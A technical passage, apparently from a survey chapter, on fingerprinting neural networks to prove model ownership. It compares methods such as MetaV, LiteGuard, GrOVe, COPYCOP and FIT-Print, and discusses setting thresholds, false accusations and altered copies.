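Pan, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *MetaV*, train the queries and the verifier together. To score a network, they feed it 100 inputs and join its outputs into one long list. The verifier, a three-layer network with 100 units in each hidden layer, turns this list into a probability p that the network is a copy. Training adjusts both the inputs and the verifier to maximise

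ln p(F) + average of ln p(M₊) + average of ln(1 − p(M₋))

where F is the protected model, M₊ stands for the copies in the reference pool and M₋ for the independent models. Computing gradients through the whole pool at every step would be slow, so each step uses the protected model, one randomly chosen copy and one randomly chosen independent model.

The gradients pass back through these networks to the inputs. If every network predicts nearly the same dose for an input, that input gives the verifier no useful information, so training moves it to where the copies still agree with the protected model but the independent models do not. The objective does not require inputs to look like real patients or photographs. A service that rejects implausible inputs might therefore refuse the queries, but Pan and colleagues assume that the suspect answers all of them.

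The owner needs the weights of the protected model and of every network in the pool, but only query access to the suspect. The verifier uses the suspect's full output, such as the probabilities of all the classes, whereas IPGuard needs only the top label. All the networks must have inputs and outputs of the same size. TAFA, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, was less general because, according to Yang and colleagues, it assumes that the network uses ReLU units and returns continuous values.

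Pan and colleagues tested MetaV on three protected models. One sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven classes, one predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin from 31 facts about a patient, and one generates pictures of clothes. For each, they made 70 copies and 70 independent models, then randomly assigned half of the 140 to the training pool and the rest to the test.

On the skin images, MetaV had an ARUC of 0.86, compared with about 0.27 for IPGuard, the best competing method. On the other two tasks, which IPGuard cannot handle, MetaV's ARUC was above 0.98. MetaV also identified all 70 test models correctly on the skin task, but Pan and colleagues chose the threshold using the test set. The result shows that a perfect threshold existed, but an owner would have had to find it in advance.

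The test copies also closely resembled the training copies, because the same recipes produced both. On the skin task, 48 of the 70 copies were pruned versions of the protected model, with two copies for each pruning rate, so many test copies probably had a nearly identical counterpart among the training copies. The pruning removed up to 90% of the weights or fifteen sixteenths of the filters. Cao and colleagues had stopped pruning once a copy lost three points of accuracy, which may partly explain why IPGuard scored 0.94 in their test on CIFAR-10 but much lower here.

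Making the fingerprint took 202 seconds, not much longer than IPGuard's 177, but training the pool of networks takes far longer. MetaV's ARUC rose steadily as the pool grew, so an owner who trains fewer networks gets a worse fingerprint. Pan and colleagues estimate that training the more than 100 suspect networks needed for ImageNet would take over 50 days on mid-range hardware, so they used only small images.

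### LiteGuard: a small verifier for each query

Yang and colleagues designed LiteGuard for owners who can obtain only a few networks for training. MetaV trains many parameters together, so with a small pool of networks it can memorise them instead of learning what distinguishes copies in general.

For N queries of F numbers each, a model with O outputs, and a verifier with L layers and H units per hidden layer, Yang and colleagues count the parameters that MetaV trains together as

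N·F + N·O·H + (L − 2)·H² + H

The warfarin model has 31 inputs and one output, so MetaV's 100 queries contain 3,100 trainable numbers. Its verifier has 100 × 100 weights into the first hidden layer, another 100 × 100 into the second and 100 into the final score, or 20,100 in all. Training adjusts all 23,200 numbers together.

LiteGuard gives every query its own verifier and trains each query-verifier pair separately, so it adjusts only F + O numbers at a time. For the warfarin model, that would be 32. For CIFAR-100, where a picture has F = 3,072 numbers and the model returns O = 100 probabilities, it is 3,172, compared with 1,317,300 for MetaV.

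Each verifier is a single weighted sum:

v(y) = σ(w · y)

Here y is the model's output for the query, w is a list of trainable weights, and σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the weighted sum w · y into a score between 0 and 1. The owner averages the scores of all the verifiers and flags the suspect if the average exceeds a threshold.

For one query, suppose that w is (1, 4, −6) and that three networks give these probabilities for three classes:

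| Network | Output | Weighted sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected model | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Copied model | (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Independent model | (0.60, 0.10, 0.30) | −0.8 | 0.31 |

All three networks predict the same class, so counting matching labels would not separate them. The verifier can distinguish the independent model from the copy because the independent model gives the third class a higher probability.

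The loss for a query and its verifier is

0.5 × (−ln v_F) + 1.0 × (−ln v₊) + 1.5 × (−ln(1 − v₋))

where v_F, v₊ and v₋ are the scores of the protected model, a copy and an independent model. In the example, the three terms are 0.17, 0.40 and 0.56, which add up to 1.13. The weights balance the two sides, with 1.5 in total for copies and 1.5 for independent models. Training reduces the loss by changing both w and the query.

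The training snapshots, or *checkpoints*, that LiteGuard adds to the pool require almost no extra work, since the owner has to train the networks anyway. For example, Yang and colleagues trained the image network for 600 passes through the data and took a snapshot every 20 passes from the 400th onwards. Very early snapshots give almost random outputs, and very late ones hardly differ from the finished network. In tests with 120 passes, the results were best when the snapshots started between the 35th and the 85th pass.

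LiteGuard did much better when each query had its own verifier. On CIFAR-100, its AUC fell from 0.936 to 0.906 when groups of ten queries shared a verifier, and to 0.853 with groups of fifty. On a set of molecules, making the verifiers more complex by adding layers lowered the AUC from 0.803 with one layer to 0.725 with four.

Because each pair is trained separately, an owner can also add queries later without retraining the others, or send only some of them if the suspect's service is expensive. With MetaV, the owner has to retrain everything when the set of queries changes.

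### A comparison with one network in each set

Yang and colleagues compared LiteGuard with earlier methods on five tasks. For each task, they tested 91 copies, including the protected model itself, and 100 independent models. The AUCs were:

| Method | CIFAR-100 images | Protein properties | Housing data | QM9 molecules | Weather series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | 0.708 | – | – | – | – |
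| Universal perturbations | 0.752 | – | – | – | – |
| ADV-TRA | 0.845 | – | – | – | – |
| GNNFingers | – | – | – | 0.608 | – |
| MetaV | 0.676 | 0.824 | 0.783 | 0.598 | 0.854 |
| LiteGuard | 0.936 | 0.902 | 0.977 | 0.803 | 0.971 |

LiteGuard came first on every task, but Yang and colleagues were testing their own method under conditions that suited it. The training set of copies contained the protected model and its snapshots but no altered copies, and the training set of independent models contained one network and its snapshots. Training on so few models handicaps MetaV and GNNFingers, a method for graph neural networks, because both were built for large pools. It also handicaps the universal-perturbation method, whose encoder normally learns from ten extra networks. IPGuard and ADV-TRA lost much less because they search for their inputs on the protected model alone.

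MetaV improved with more networks. On the QM9 molecules, its AUC rose from 0.598 with one network in each set to 0.849 with ten, and with thirty it slightly exceeded the 0.944 that LiteGuard reached with five. LiteGuard's main benefit is therefore that it requires training fewer networks, so an owner who already has dozens of suitable ones gains much less from it. The number of networks may also explain why MetaV scored below IPGuard here after beating it easily in the test by Pan and colleagues.

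The result for GNNFingers is especially uncertain. Its AUC varied so much across five runs that the 95% confidence interval is 0.403 to 0.813. This overlaps LiteGuard's interval of 0.799 to 0.807, although Yang and colleagues write that none of the intervals overlap.

A verifier trained on so few networks might learn the wrong distinction. On CIFAR-100, the protected model was a ResNet-18 and the only independent model in training was a DenseNet-169, so a verifier could have told them apart by architecture alone. The results for fine-tuned copies suggest that LiteGuard did not rely only on architecture. The independent models in the test came from nine architectures, including ResNet-18. If they were spread evenly, about 11 of the 100 were ResNet-18s. If those 11 had scored like copies, the AUC for fine-tuned copies would have been about 0.94, but it was 0.996.

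Distilled copies were harder to recognise. LiteGuard's AUC for them was 0.786 on CIFAR-100, below ADV-TRA's 0.816, and 0.645 on the molecule task. It was 0.534 on the protein task, hardly better than guessing, but 0.991 on the housing and weather tasks. The protein model returns a single number for each input, so a student trained on its outputs may learn little more than it would from the true values. The housing and weather models generate whole records or series, which may contain more of the original's peculiarities. The only copies in the training set were the protected model and its snapshots, so it included no distilled networks.

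### Why graphs need different queries

A graph neural network computes an *embedding* for each node in a graph, a list of numbers that describes the node and its surroundings. In a graph of research papers, each paper is a node and might start with a list of the words it contains. The first layer combines each node's list with those of its neighbours, and the next layer does the same with the results, so information travels one link further with each layer. A final classifier can turn the embedding into a label, such as the paper's subject.

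GraphSAGE, a common architecture, joins each node's own numbers to the average of its neighbours' numbers, so a change to one node affects its neighbours. If we ignore the trained weights, a paper with the value 1 and two neighbours with the values 3 and 5 gets (1, 4). If the owner raises the 5 to 7, the paper gets (1, 5), even though the paper itself hasn't changed.

Small changes to graph data may also be impossible, because a word is either in a paper or not and a link either exists or does not, whereas an owner can make a pixel slightly brighter. Waheed and colleagues report that the best published attack on graph networks succeeded 35% of the time, while attacks on image classifiers can succeed almost every time. Near-boundary inputs are still possible for graphs, and the AnaFP experiments included graph data, but most graph fingerprinting methods don't involve searching for a boundary.

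An owner who fears extraction cannot easily rely on watermarks instead. In *GraphIP-Bench*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested twelve extraction attacks and twelve kinds of defence on graph networks. Several watermarks were easy to verify on the protected model but lost most of their signal on the extracted copy. The benchmark did not include GNNFingers or GrOVe, the two best-known graph fingerprints, so it does not show whether they do better.

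### GNNFingers: graphs as queries

*GNNFingers* (2024), from the same university as MetaV, applies a similar idea to graphs. Each query is an artificial graph, and the method chooses both its node features and its links. A verification module then uses the suspect model's outputs to determine whether the model is a copy. The owner only needs to send graphs to the suspect model and read its predictions.

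The method covers graph classification, node classification, predicting missing links and judging whether two graphs match. In the original tests, it correctly identified all 200 suspect models for both graph classification and node classification. The later AUC of 0.608 on molecules does not necessarily conflict with this result, because it came from training sets with one network each. Together, the results suggest that *GNNFingers* depends heavily on its pool, and Yang and colleagues rate the resources needed to train that pool as high.

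### GrOVe: comparing embeddings

GrOVe, the method of Waheed and colleagues, needs only ordinary graphs as queries. A trusted third party chooses a graph of the same kind as the protected model's training data and sends it to both models. The fingerprint is the set of embeddings that the protected model returns. Because the accuser does not choose the graph, they cannot pick misleading queries.

For every node, the third party subtracts one model's embedding from the other's, entry by entry, and squares the differences. If the protected model returns (1.0, 2.0, 0.5) and the suspect returns (1.1, 1.8, 0.5), the result is (0.01, 0.04, 0). Waheed and colleagues first tried a threshold on the overall distance, but the distances for copies and independent models overlapped. They therefore trained a small verifier on the squared differences, which lets it weight some entries more than others.

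The verifier labels each node "similar" or "not similar", and the third party flags the suspect if more than half are similar. The exact threshold hardly matters, because the verifier labeled about 90% of the nodes similar for copies and about 10% for independent models.

A small pool is enough because every node provides a training example. Waheed and colleagues used three independent models and two extracted copies for each protected model. On their largest test graph, which has 3,449 nodes, these five networks provide more than 17,000 examples. MetaV joins all of a network's outputs into one list, so it gets only one example from each network.

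Waheed and colleagues tested GrOVe on six datasets and three architectures. They trained the independent models on the same data as the protected model, which makes a false accusation more likely, and gave the thief different data, which makes a copy harder to recognise. GrOVe caught every extracted copy, even when the thief had to estimate the links in the graph. It wrongly flagged 3.4% of independent models on a network of Amazon products, 2.2% on one set of research papers, 0.2% on another and none on the other three datasets.

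Fine-tuning the copies, or extracting a second copy from the first, did not help the thief avoid detection, but on most datasets GrOVe began to miss copies once the thief had pruned 20% to 30% of the weights. Adding pruned copies to the verifier's training data fixed this for pruning rates up to 40%, beyond which the copies lost more than five points of accuracy. Training the networks and the verifier usually took less than three hours for each protected model.

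GrOVe needs much more access to a model than a method that reads only labels. Many services return only a label, in which case the third party has to compute the embeddings from the model's weights. Both companies must also have registered their models beforehand, and must either submit them for inspection or use cryptographic methods that keep the weights secret. In *Revisiting Black-box Ownership Verification for Graph Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) concluded that existing methods for graph networks either impose unrealistic conditions or are not accurate enough when the owner can only send queries.

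GrOVe also relies on the copy's embeddings resembling the original's. Waheed and colleagues acknowledged that it might miss a copy if the thief did not try to match the protected model closely, though they knew of no such attack on graph networks.

### When the thief disguises the embeddings

A thief can change the embeddings without making them less useful, for instance by rotating them all in the same way, which preserves the distances between nodes. To catch this, Waheed and colleagues have the third party check the suspect model for unusual layers that transform the output. But Nandakumar and Chakrabarti (2026), in *COPYCOP*, point out that a thief can train the copy to produce the transformed embeddings directly. Such a copy could consist entirely of ordinary layers, so the inspection would find nothing.

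In their tests, rotating a copy's embeddings and multiplying them by 5 changed the outcome of 28% to 48% of GrOVe's comparisons between the copy and an independent model on three architectures, but none on two others. GrOVe does not work if the copy's embeddings have a different number of entries, because it computes the difference entry by entry.

COPYCOP looks for *stationary points*, where a tiny change to one node's features in a certain direction leaves its embedding almost unchanged. Any smooth transformation of the embedding also stays almost unchanged there, so a disguised copy has the same stationary points. An independent model usually has different ones.

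Suppose the protected model's embedding is a single number, x² − 4x, which is stationary at x = 2. Raising x from 2 to 2.1 changes the embedding from −4 to −3.99, or by 0.25%. At a random point, say x = 5, the same step changes it from 5 to 5.61, or by 12.2%. COPYCOP's score is the average change at the protected model's stationary points divided by the average change at random points, and the owner flags suspects with low scores. Here the score is 0.25/12.2, or about 0.02. A thief who triples every embedding gets the same score, because the percentages stay the same. An independent model with the embedding x² − 6x changes by 2.4% at x = 2 and 8.2% at x = 5, which gives a score of about 0.29.

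Nandakumar and Chakrabarti tested extracted copies on 14 datasets. The average AUC ranged from 0.89 to 1.00, depending on the architecture, and 20 to 40 stationary points were usually enough. The owner can find these points without a reference pool but needs some independent models to set the threshold.

COPYCOP is less robust than GrOVe against at least one disguise. Adding a constant to each entry of the embeddings changed up to 26% of COPYCOP's comparisons and none of GrOVe's, because the shift alters the percentages that COPYCOP's score depends on.

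### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends most on what the suspect model outputs. The owner needs a method that counts matches if the model returns only labels, and a verifier if the model is not a classifier. The choice among verifiers depends more on how many networks the owner can train than on the headline results, which come from pools of very different sizes.

| Method | Access to the suspect | Output it reads | Reference pool | Data | Dependence on boundaries |
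|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | Queries | Top label | None for the search; some networks to tune the margin | Images | High: every input lies near one |
| Conferrable examples | Queries | Top label | 36 networks for CIFAR-10 | Images | Indirect: the inputs are adversarial examples |
| Universal perturbations | Queries | Class probabilities | 10 networks | Images | High: relies on the overall shape |
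| MetaV | Queries | Full output of any kind | About 70 networks | Any input of fixed size | None |
| LiteGuard | Queries | Full output of any kind | One independent network; more help | Images, tables, series and graphs | None |
| GNNFingers | Queries | Predictions for graphs, nodes or links | Large | Graphs | None required |
| GrOVe | Queries, plus inspection by a third party | Node embeddings of equal length | 5 networks, or 16 with pruned copies | Graphs | None |
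| COPYCOP | Queries | Node embeddings of any length | Independent models for the threshold | Graphs | None |

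## Setting the threshold and avoiding false accusations

Every method so far produces a score, such as a matching rate of 0.58 or a verifier's average of 0.71. The owner compares this score with a threshold to decide whether the model is a copy. A threshold that is too high misses copies, and one that is too low leads to false accusations. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, point out that wrongly concluding a model was copied can lead to an investigation or a lawsuit, or make developers withdraw a sound model and train another.

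### From a score to a verdict

The owner first needs independent models that played no part in building the fingerprint. Models that helped to select the inputs score low because the owner chose inputs that give them low scores. Godinot and colleagues note that the owner needs separate models for calibration whether the method measures a distance between answers or uses a trained verifier.

The owner uses these models' scores to set the threshold. With 200 independent models and a 5% tolerance for false accusations, the owner can set the threshold at the tenth-highest score, so that the test would flag ten of the models.

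Liu and colleagues describe three other rules. The threshold can be the highest score of any independent model, the lowest score of any extracted copy, or the midpoint between the two. For conferrable examples on CIFAR-10, these rules gave thresholds of 28%, 87% and 57.5%. A suspect model that matched on 60% of the inputs would count as a copy under the first and third rules but as independent under the second. Liu and colleagues consider the midpoint the most sensible in practice. They also want a third party to set one threshold for all claims before it receives any, which would require it to train its own model and build its own fingerprint.

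The owner should write down the fingerprint, the threshold and the number of queries before contacting the suspect's service. An owner who has already seen a suspect score 0.38 can usually find a respectable reason for a threshold of 0.35. Repeated attempts also make a false alarm more likely. If an owner tries five unrelated fingerprints on an innocent suspect, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one match is 23%. Testing twenty innocent suspects once each gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The owner should therefore report every suspect tested, along with the false alarm rate and the number and kind of independent models used to estimate it.

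### What 80 clean results can show

In the CIFAR-10 test by Cao and colleagues, none of the 80 independent models matched on more than 9% of the inputs, so a threshold of 50% would have caused no false alarms. The true false-alarm rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance that 80 independent models all pass is (1 − p)⁸⁰. With a true rate of 1%, all 80 would still pass 45% of the time. The chance drops to 5% when p is about 3.7%, so the owner can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3.7%.

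| Independent models tested, none flagged | Upper limit on the false alarm rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to the ImageNet test by Cao and colleagues, which had ten independent models.

These limits assume that the tested models resemble the ones the owner will meet later, but 20 of the 80 were too inaccurate for a rival to sell. Ten were random forests with an accuracy of about 40%, and ten were small, old-fashioned networks with about 65%, while the protected model had 91%. The other 60 give an upper limit of 4.9%. The wide gap between 9% and the scores of the copies is a good reason to expect a much lower rate of false accusations, but 60 models are too few to establish one on their own.

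### How often an accusation is right

The share of accusations that are correct depends partly on how many of the suspects are copies, so a false alarm rate of 5% does not mean that 95% of accusations are right. Suppose an owner screens 10,000 services, of which 1 in 100 runs a copy. The owner's test detects 80% of copies and wrongly flags 5% of independent models. It therefore flags 80 of the 100 copies and 495 of the 9,900 independent models, so only 80 of the 575 accusations, or about 14%, are correct.

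Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% raises the share of accusations that are right to 45%, and lowering it to 0.1% raises the share to 89%. But to demonstrate a rate of 0.1%, the owner would need to test about 3,000 independent models without a single false alarm. Other evidence is usually easier to get. If an owner tests only services that already look suspicious, perhaps because a former employee founded the company, and half of them run copies, 94% of the accusations are right even with a 5% false alarm rate.

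Published success rates can be misleading when many of the tested models are copies. Nikolić and colleagues tested whether language models descended from particular earlier ones, and 90% to 95% of their positive verdicts were correct. But in the larger of their two collections, 383 of the 531 models were derived from another model. The same test's positive verdicts would be correct less often in a market where copies are rare.

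### Why 100 queries are not 100 trials

Suppose independent models match a fingerprint on 20% of its inputs on average, and a suspect matches on 40 of 100. If each input independently had a 20% chance of matching, 40 or more matches would occur about once in 280,000 tests. An owner might present that number as near-certain proof of copying.

The 100 answers all come from one network, though, and its training data, architecture and starting weights affect every answer. A network that happens to resemble the protected model will therefore match it on many inputs at once. The owner can measure this effect by testing many independently trained models. If the queries were separate trials, these models' matching rates would have a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.04. If the owner finds 0.10 instead, the 100 queries give only as much information as 16 separate trials, because √(0.2 × 0.8/16)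 = 0.10. The suspect's rate of 0.40 is then two standard deviations above the average. If the rates follow a bell curve, about one independently trained model in 44 scores at least that high.

More queries would hardly help, because they make the estimate of this suspect's matching rate more precise without reducing the differences between independent models. In the example, the standard deviation would still be about 0.09 with 10,000 queries.

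Real matching rates can vary even more. Cao and colleagues found that the 50 independent networks sharing the protected model's architecture had matching rates from 0.06 to 0.66 on the simple one-step adversarial inputs. The standard deviation of a matching rate over 100 independent trials cannot exceed 0.05, whatever the average, so luck on individual inputs cannot explain this range.

Ranking the suspect among independent models gives a sounder p-value. If it scores higher than all 80 of them, an innocent suspect of the same kind would have had a 1 in 81 chance of ranking first. The owner can lower that figure only by adding more models, not by making more queries. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) similarly argues that people trying to prove a company used their data must know how the test score is distributed when the accusation is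 false, because otherwise they cannot bound the false alarm rate.

Several published tests, including the t-test of Peng and colleagues, calculate their p-values over queries. Nikolić and colleagues send random prompts to a suspect language model and count how often its next token (a word or piece of a word) matches the suspected parent's. They also count its matches with each of a set of unrelated control models, then test whether it matches the suspected parent significantly more often than it matches every control. If the suspect matches the parent on 50% of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 44%, the p-value for the difference is about 0.004. With the same percentages on 10,000 prompts, it would be below one in a quadrillion. The difference could still arise because the suspect and the suspected parent were trained on similar medical texts and the controls were not. Nikolić and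 colleagues acknowledge that their 5% significance level limits only the errors from sampling prompts, and that no formula bounds the errors from shared subject matter or badly chosen controls.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) also needs independent samples for its guarantee. Its null hypothesis is that all candidate parents are equally close to the suspect. Rejecting it shows that one candidate is closer than the others, which can happen without any copying.

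In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) show that a statistically significant result can still lead to a false accusation. Dataset inference is a fingerprint that looks for traces of the owner's private training data in a suspect model. It measures how far private and public samples lie from the model's decision boundary, which can take 30,000 queries for 100 samples, and then tests whether the distances differ between the two groups. Szyller and colleagues found that it confidently flagged independent models trained on separate data from the same source. In a simplified linear case, they calculated a false alarm probability of 31% even with 10,000 private samples. For more realistic, nonlinear models, they proved that false alarms occur however much private data the owner reveals.

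### Which models count as independent

The false alarm rate also depends on which models the owner counts as independent. Godinot and colleagues give the example of a network trained on a different dataset, which is easy to tell apart from the protected model. Independent networks with the same architecture and training data as the protected model are more likely to match it by accident, so an owner who leaves them out when calibrating the threshold will underestimate the false alarm rate.

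Models that share a pretrained base are harder to classify as independent or copied. Yang and colleagues define independent models as those trained from scratch without access to the protected model, so their definition does not cover models that two companies each fine-tune from the same public network. The owner should include other models built on that base when setting the threshold, and should also run the fingerprint on the base itself. If the base matches, a match with the rival's model is not evidence that the rival copied the owner's model.

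The controls must also cover similar subject matter to the model being tested. Nikolić and colleagues give the example of testing a specialised code model with general language models as controls, which makes ordinary similarities between code models look suspicious. Controls that secretly descend from the protected model cause the opposite error, because they raise the baseline and hide real copies.

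If a customer fine-tunes the protected model under a licence, the test should flag the result as a copy, but an accusation of theft would be false. An owner should therefore check the list of licensees before accusing anyone. Definitions of theft also vary. Liu and colleagues explain that dataset inference treats a model as stolen if it was trained on the owner's data, even if nobody copied the owner's model.

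### What a match shows about descent

With a well-calibrated threshold, a match is evidence that the suspect model was derived from the protected model, the protected model from the suspect, or both from a third. The match alone cannot distinguish these cases, but reliable dates can rule out some of them.

A match also doesn't establish how the copy was made. A company may have stolen the weights, extracted the model through queries, or bought it in good faith from someone who did. The type of fingerprint sometimes helps narrow this down. Extracted copies rarely match IPGuard's fingerprint points, so a near-perfect match on them suggests that someone copied the weights. However, a licensed copy would produce the same score as a stolen one.

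Whether the copying broke the law depends on licences and contracts, which no query can reveal.

### Owners who cheat

A dishonest owner can search for inputs on which unrelated models agree, register them as a fingerprint, and then accuse a competitor whose model gives the expected answers. Liu and colleagues (USENIX Security Symposium, 2024) call this a *false claim*. The dishonest owner keeps the examples that transfer to independent models, which an honest user of conferrable examples would discard.

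Liu and colleagues made the task deliberately hard for the accuser. The accuser had to register the evidence before the suspect model existed, so they could neither query it nor know its architecture. They did have data similar to the suspect's training data. The study covered four watermarks and two fingerprints, with 100 inputs per claim. For conferrable examples, the innocent models scored as follows:

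| | CIFAR-10 | Ten ImageNet classes | Amazon Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold from independent models | 28% | 14% | 21% |
| Compromise threshold | 57.5% | 30% | 28.5% |
| Threshold from extracted copies | 87% | 46% | 36% |
| Matching rate of the innocent model | 94–99% | 73–94% | 68% |

Liu and colleagues knew nothing about the training data or design of Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis service. With the compromise threshold, false claims succeeded against all six schemes on every dataset. Most also succeeded with the threshold from extracted copies, the strictest for an accuser.

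The accuser can claim a model that is more accurate than their own. On CIFAR-10, a network with 75% accuracy was enough to claim one with 86%. Generating the inputs took less than 20 minutes, excluding the time to train a few helper networks.

The low false alarm rates in earlier tests are consistent with this, because they describe inputs that an honest owner made by the prescribed method. Those rates don't protect the accused when the accuser is free to choose the inputs.

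### Registration and checks by a third party

One defence is dated registration. The owner deposits a cryptographic commitment to their identity, the model, the inputs and the expected answers, and a trusted service records the date. If both sides have registered, the earlier date wins. This prevents someone from obtaining a competitor's model and then inventing a fingerprint for it. Without a date, cheating is also harder to detect, because the accuser can tailor the inputs so that the suspect model matches them and other independent models do not.

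Registration does not stop a dishonest accuser who deposits transferable inputs in advance, as the accusers in the study did, so the third party also has to examine the inputs. Liu and colleagues suggest that it train several independent models and reject any fingerprint that identifies all of them as copies. An accuser might use repeated disputes to learn how to pass this check, so the third party should limit the number of disputes or charge for them.

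Alternatively, the third party can generate the fingerprint itself. This works better for fingerprints than for watermarks, because fingerprint inputs can be made at any time after training. The owner registers only the model, and the third party makes the inputs only if a dispute arises, which saves work because most models are never disputed.

Liu and colleagues considered two further defences. The accuser could supply a cryptographic proof of having followed the prescribed method, but the proof would have to cover the training of the model, which would take far too much computation. Alternatively, innocent companies could protect themselves with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this cut the innocent model's matching rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, below the compromise threshold for conferrable examples. But it also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes 3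 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. It would be odd to ask honest companies to accept these drawbacks, especially since a thief can use the same training to hide a copy.

*iSeal* (2025) instead has the owner plant a secret in the model during training and a third party assign the queries, so only whoever trained the model should be able to make a valid claim. But this is effectively a watermark, so the owner has to plant the secret before any theft.

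### FIT-Print: answers that spell out a registered pattern

In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extend the false-claim attack to methods that compare models' full outputs. They use unusually easy images, which every competent network classifies correctly and confidently, so unrelated models give similar outputs. Against ModelDiff, the attack reduced the average distance between independent networks and a dog-breed classifier from 0.131 to 0.093, less than the 0.108 for real copies. Against Zest, the distance fell from 0.177 to 0.114 but stayed above the copies' 0.095, so that attack was less convincing than Shao and colleagues suggest.

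FIT-Print attributes false accusations to the freedom that ordinary fingerprints give the owner, since any answers count as long as the two models agree. It requires the answers to spell out a pattern that the owner has registered in advance, along with the model and the inputs. The default pattern is a 16 × 16 logo of black or white squares, encoded as 256 bits of +1 or −1.

One version of the method, FIT-ModelDiff, derives each bit from an image and a slightly altered copy. The bit is +1 if the cosine similarity between the model's probabilities for the two images is above 0.924 and −1 if it is below. For example, if the probabilities are (0.9, 0.1, 0) for the original and (0.8, 0.2, 0) for the altered image, the similarity is 0.991 and the bit is +1. If the altered image gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead, the similarity is 0.781 and the bit is −1.

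The owner uses gradient descent to find alterations that produce the logo. The loss for each bit is max(0, 0.01 − vF), where v is the result and F is the required bit. If F is +1, the loss is 0 when v is 0.067 and 0.153 when v is −0.143. Another term keeps the alterations small. The owner averages the loss over several modified copies of the protected model, so that the alterations still produce the logo after changes such as fine-tuning.

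The other version, FIT-LIME, covers random combinations of 256 rectangles in an image and estimates how much each rectangle affects the model's uncertainty. The sign of each estimate gives one bit.

To test a suspect model, the third party counts the wrong bits. If each bit from an independent model were a fair coin flip, 128 would be wrong on average, and the chance of 80 or fewer wrong bits would be below one in a billion. Shao and colleagues therefore set the threshold at an error rate of 0.316, which allows up to 80 wrong bits.

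Both versions identified all 48 copies, including 8 extracted ones and 12 adapted to another task through transfer learning. The highest error rate for a copy was 0.227. Neither version raised a false alarm in 144 comparisons with independent models, while IPGuard raised one in 30.6% of them and MetaV in 4.8%.

The 144 comparisons are weaker evidence than 144 separate models would be. Shao and colleagues started with four protected models, one for each pairing of two architectures and two datasets, and made 12 copies of each. For each protected model, the copies of the other three served as independent models. The comparisons therefore involve only 48 networks from four families. No independent family had both the same architecture and the same original dataset as the protected model.

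Another problem with the one-in-a-billion figure is that it treats queries as independent trials. When Shao and colleagues repeated the test with top labels only, independent models had an average error rate of 0.369 under FIT-ModelDiff. Coin flips would average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.03, so the bits clearly did not behave like coin flips. The test still made no errors, but the average had moved much closer to the threshold of 0.316.

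A dishonest owner could also register a FIT-ModelDiff pattern consisting only of +1s and leave the images unaltered. Every deterministic model would then match perfectly, because it gives identical answers to identical images. To prevent this, the third party would have to insist on a balanced pattern or choose one itself.

Shao and colleagues tested a cheat who optimises the inputs on independent models as well as copies. The error rates of independent models hardly changed and stayed above the threshold. Their explanation is that adversarial examples transfer less well when they must produce a particular answer. That makes cheating harder but not impossible, since Liu and colleagues made independent CIFAR-10 models give chosen wrong labels on 69% to 100% of inputs. Matching a 256-bit pattern is harder than producing a single label, but Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal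 proof that their method resists such cheating.

FIT-Print also needs a trustworthy registry, which does not yet exist. Shao and colleagues propose that intellectual property offices or AI regulators run one, but they acknowledge that the law has no mature provisions for it.

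## Testing the fingerprint against altered copies

A thief may compress a stolen network to fit on a phone, train it further for new customers, or change it only to hide where it came from. The owner can make such changes to copies of the protected model and test whether the fingerprint still identifies each one.

### How each change moves the boundary

Suppose a toy classifier takes two measurements of a photograph, a and b, and the lead of "fox" over "cat" is 3a + 0.2b − 1.5. The decision boundary is where this lead is zero. At a fingerprint input with a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the lead is 0.4, so the protected model answers "fox". These invented figures show what each change might do:

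| Condition | Lead of "fox" over "cat" | Lead at the fingerprint input |
|---|---|---|
| Protected model | 3a + 0.2b − 1.5 | 0.40 |
| Pruning | 3a − 1.5 | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.9a + 0.1b − 1.45 | 0.34 |
| Distillation | 2.5a − 0.3b − 1.4 | −0.05 |
| Adversarial training | 3a + 0.2b − 2 | −0.10 |
| Input filtering | 3a + 0.2b − 1.5, but a drops to 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Replaced output layer | No such lead exists | – |

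Pruning usually removes the weights that contribute least, so the decision boundary shifts little until a large share of the weights is gone. Fine-tuning changes all the weights, and how far the boundary shifts depends on the learning rate, the length of training and whether the data are new to the network.

Distillation trains a new network on the protected model's outputs, mostly for ordinary photographs far from the boundary. With b at 0.5, a photograph with a = 0.1 has a lead of −1.1 in the protected model and −1.3 in the distilled copy. At a = 0.9, the leads are 1.3 and 0.7. The two networks classify both photographs the same way, but the training did not force their classifications to match at a = 0.6, where the fingerprint input lies.

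Adversarial training affects fingerprint inputs more directly because many of them are adversarial examples. It tends to move the decision boundary away from ordinary images and past the fingerprint inputs.

With input filtering, the service leaves the network unchanged but alters each picture before classifying it. Godinot and colleagues list JPEG compression, equalisation (which evens out brightness) and posterisation (which reduces the number of colour shades). A filter can remove a small perturbation while leaving an ordinary photograph recognisable, so fingerprints that use altered images are more vulnerable to it than those that use natural ones.

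A thief who replaces the output layer removes the original decision boundary. The thief keeps the earlier layers, which hold most of what the network has learned, and adds new ones for another task. If the new model draws boxes around objects, it has no single label for an image to compare with the original's.

### AnaFP's comparison

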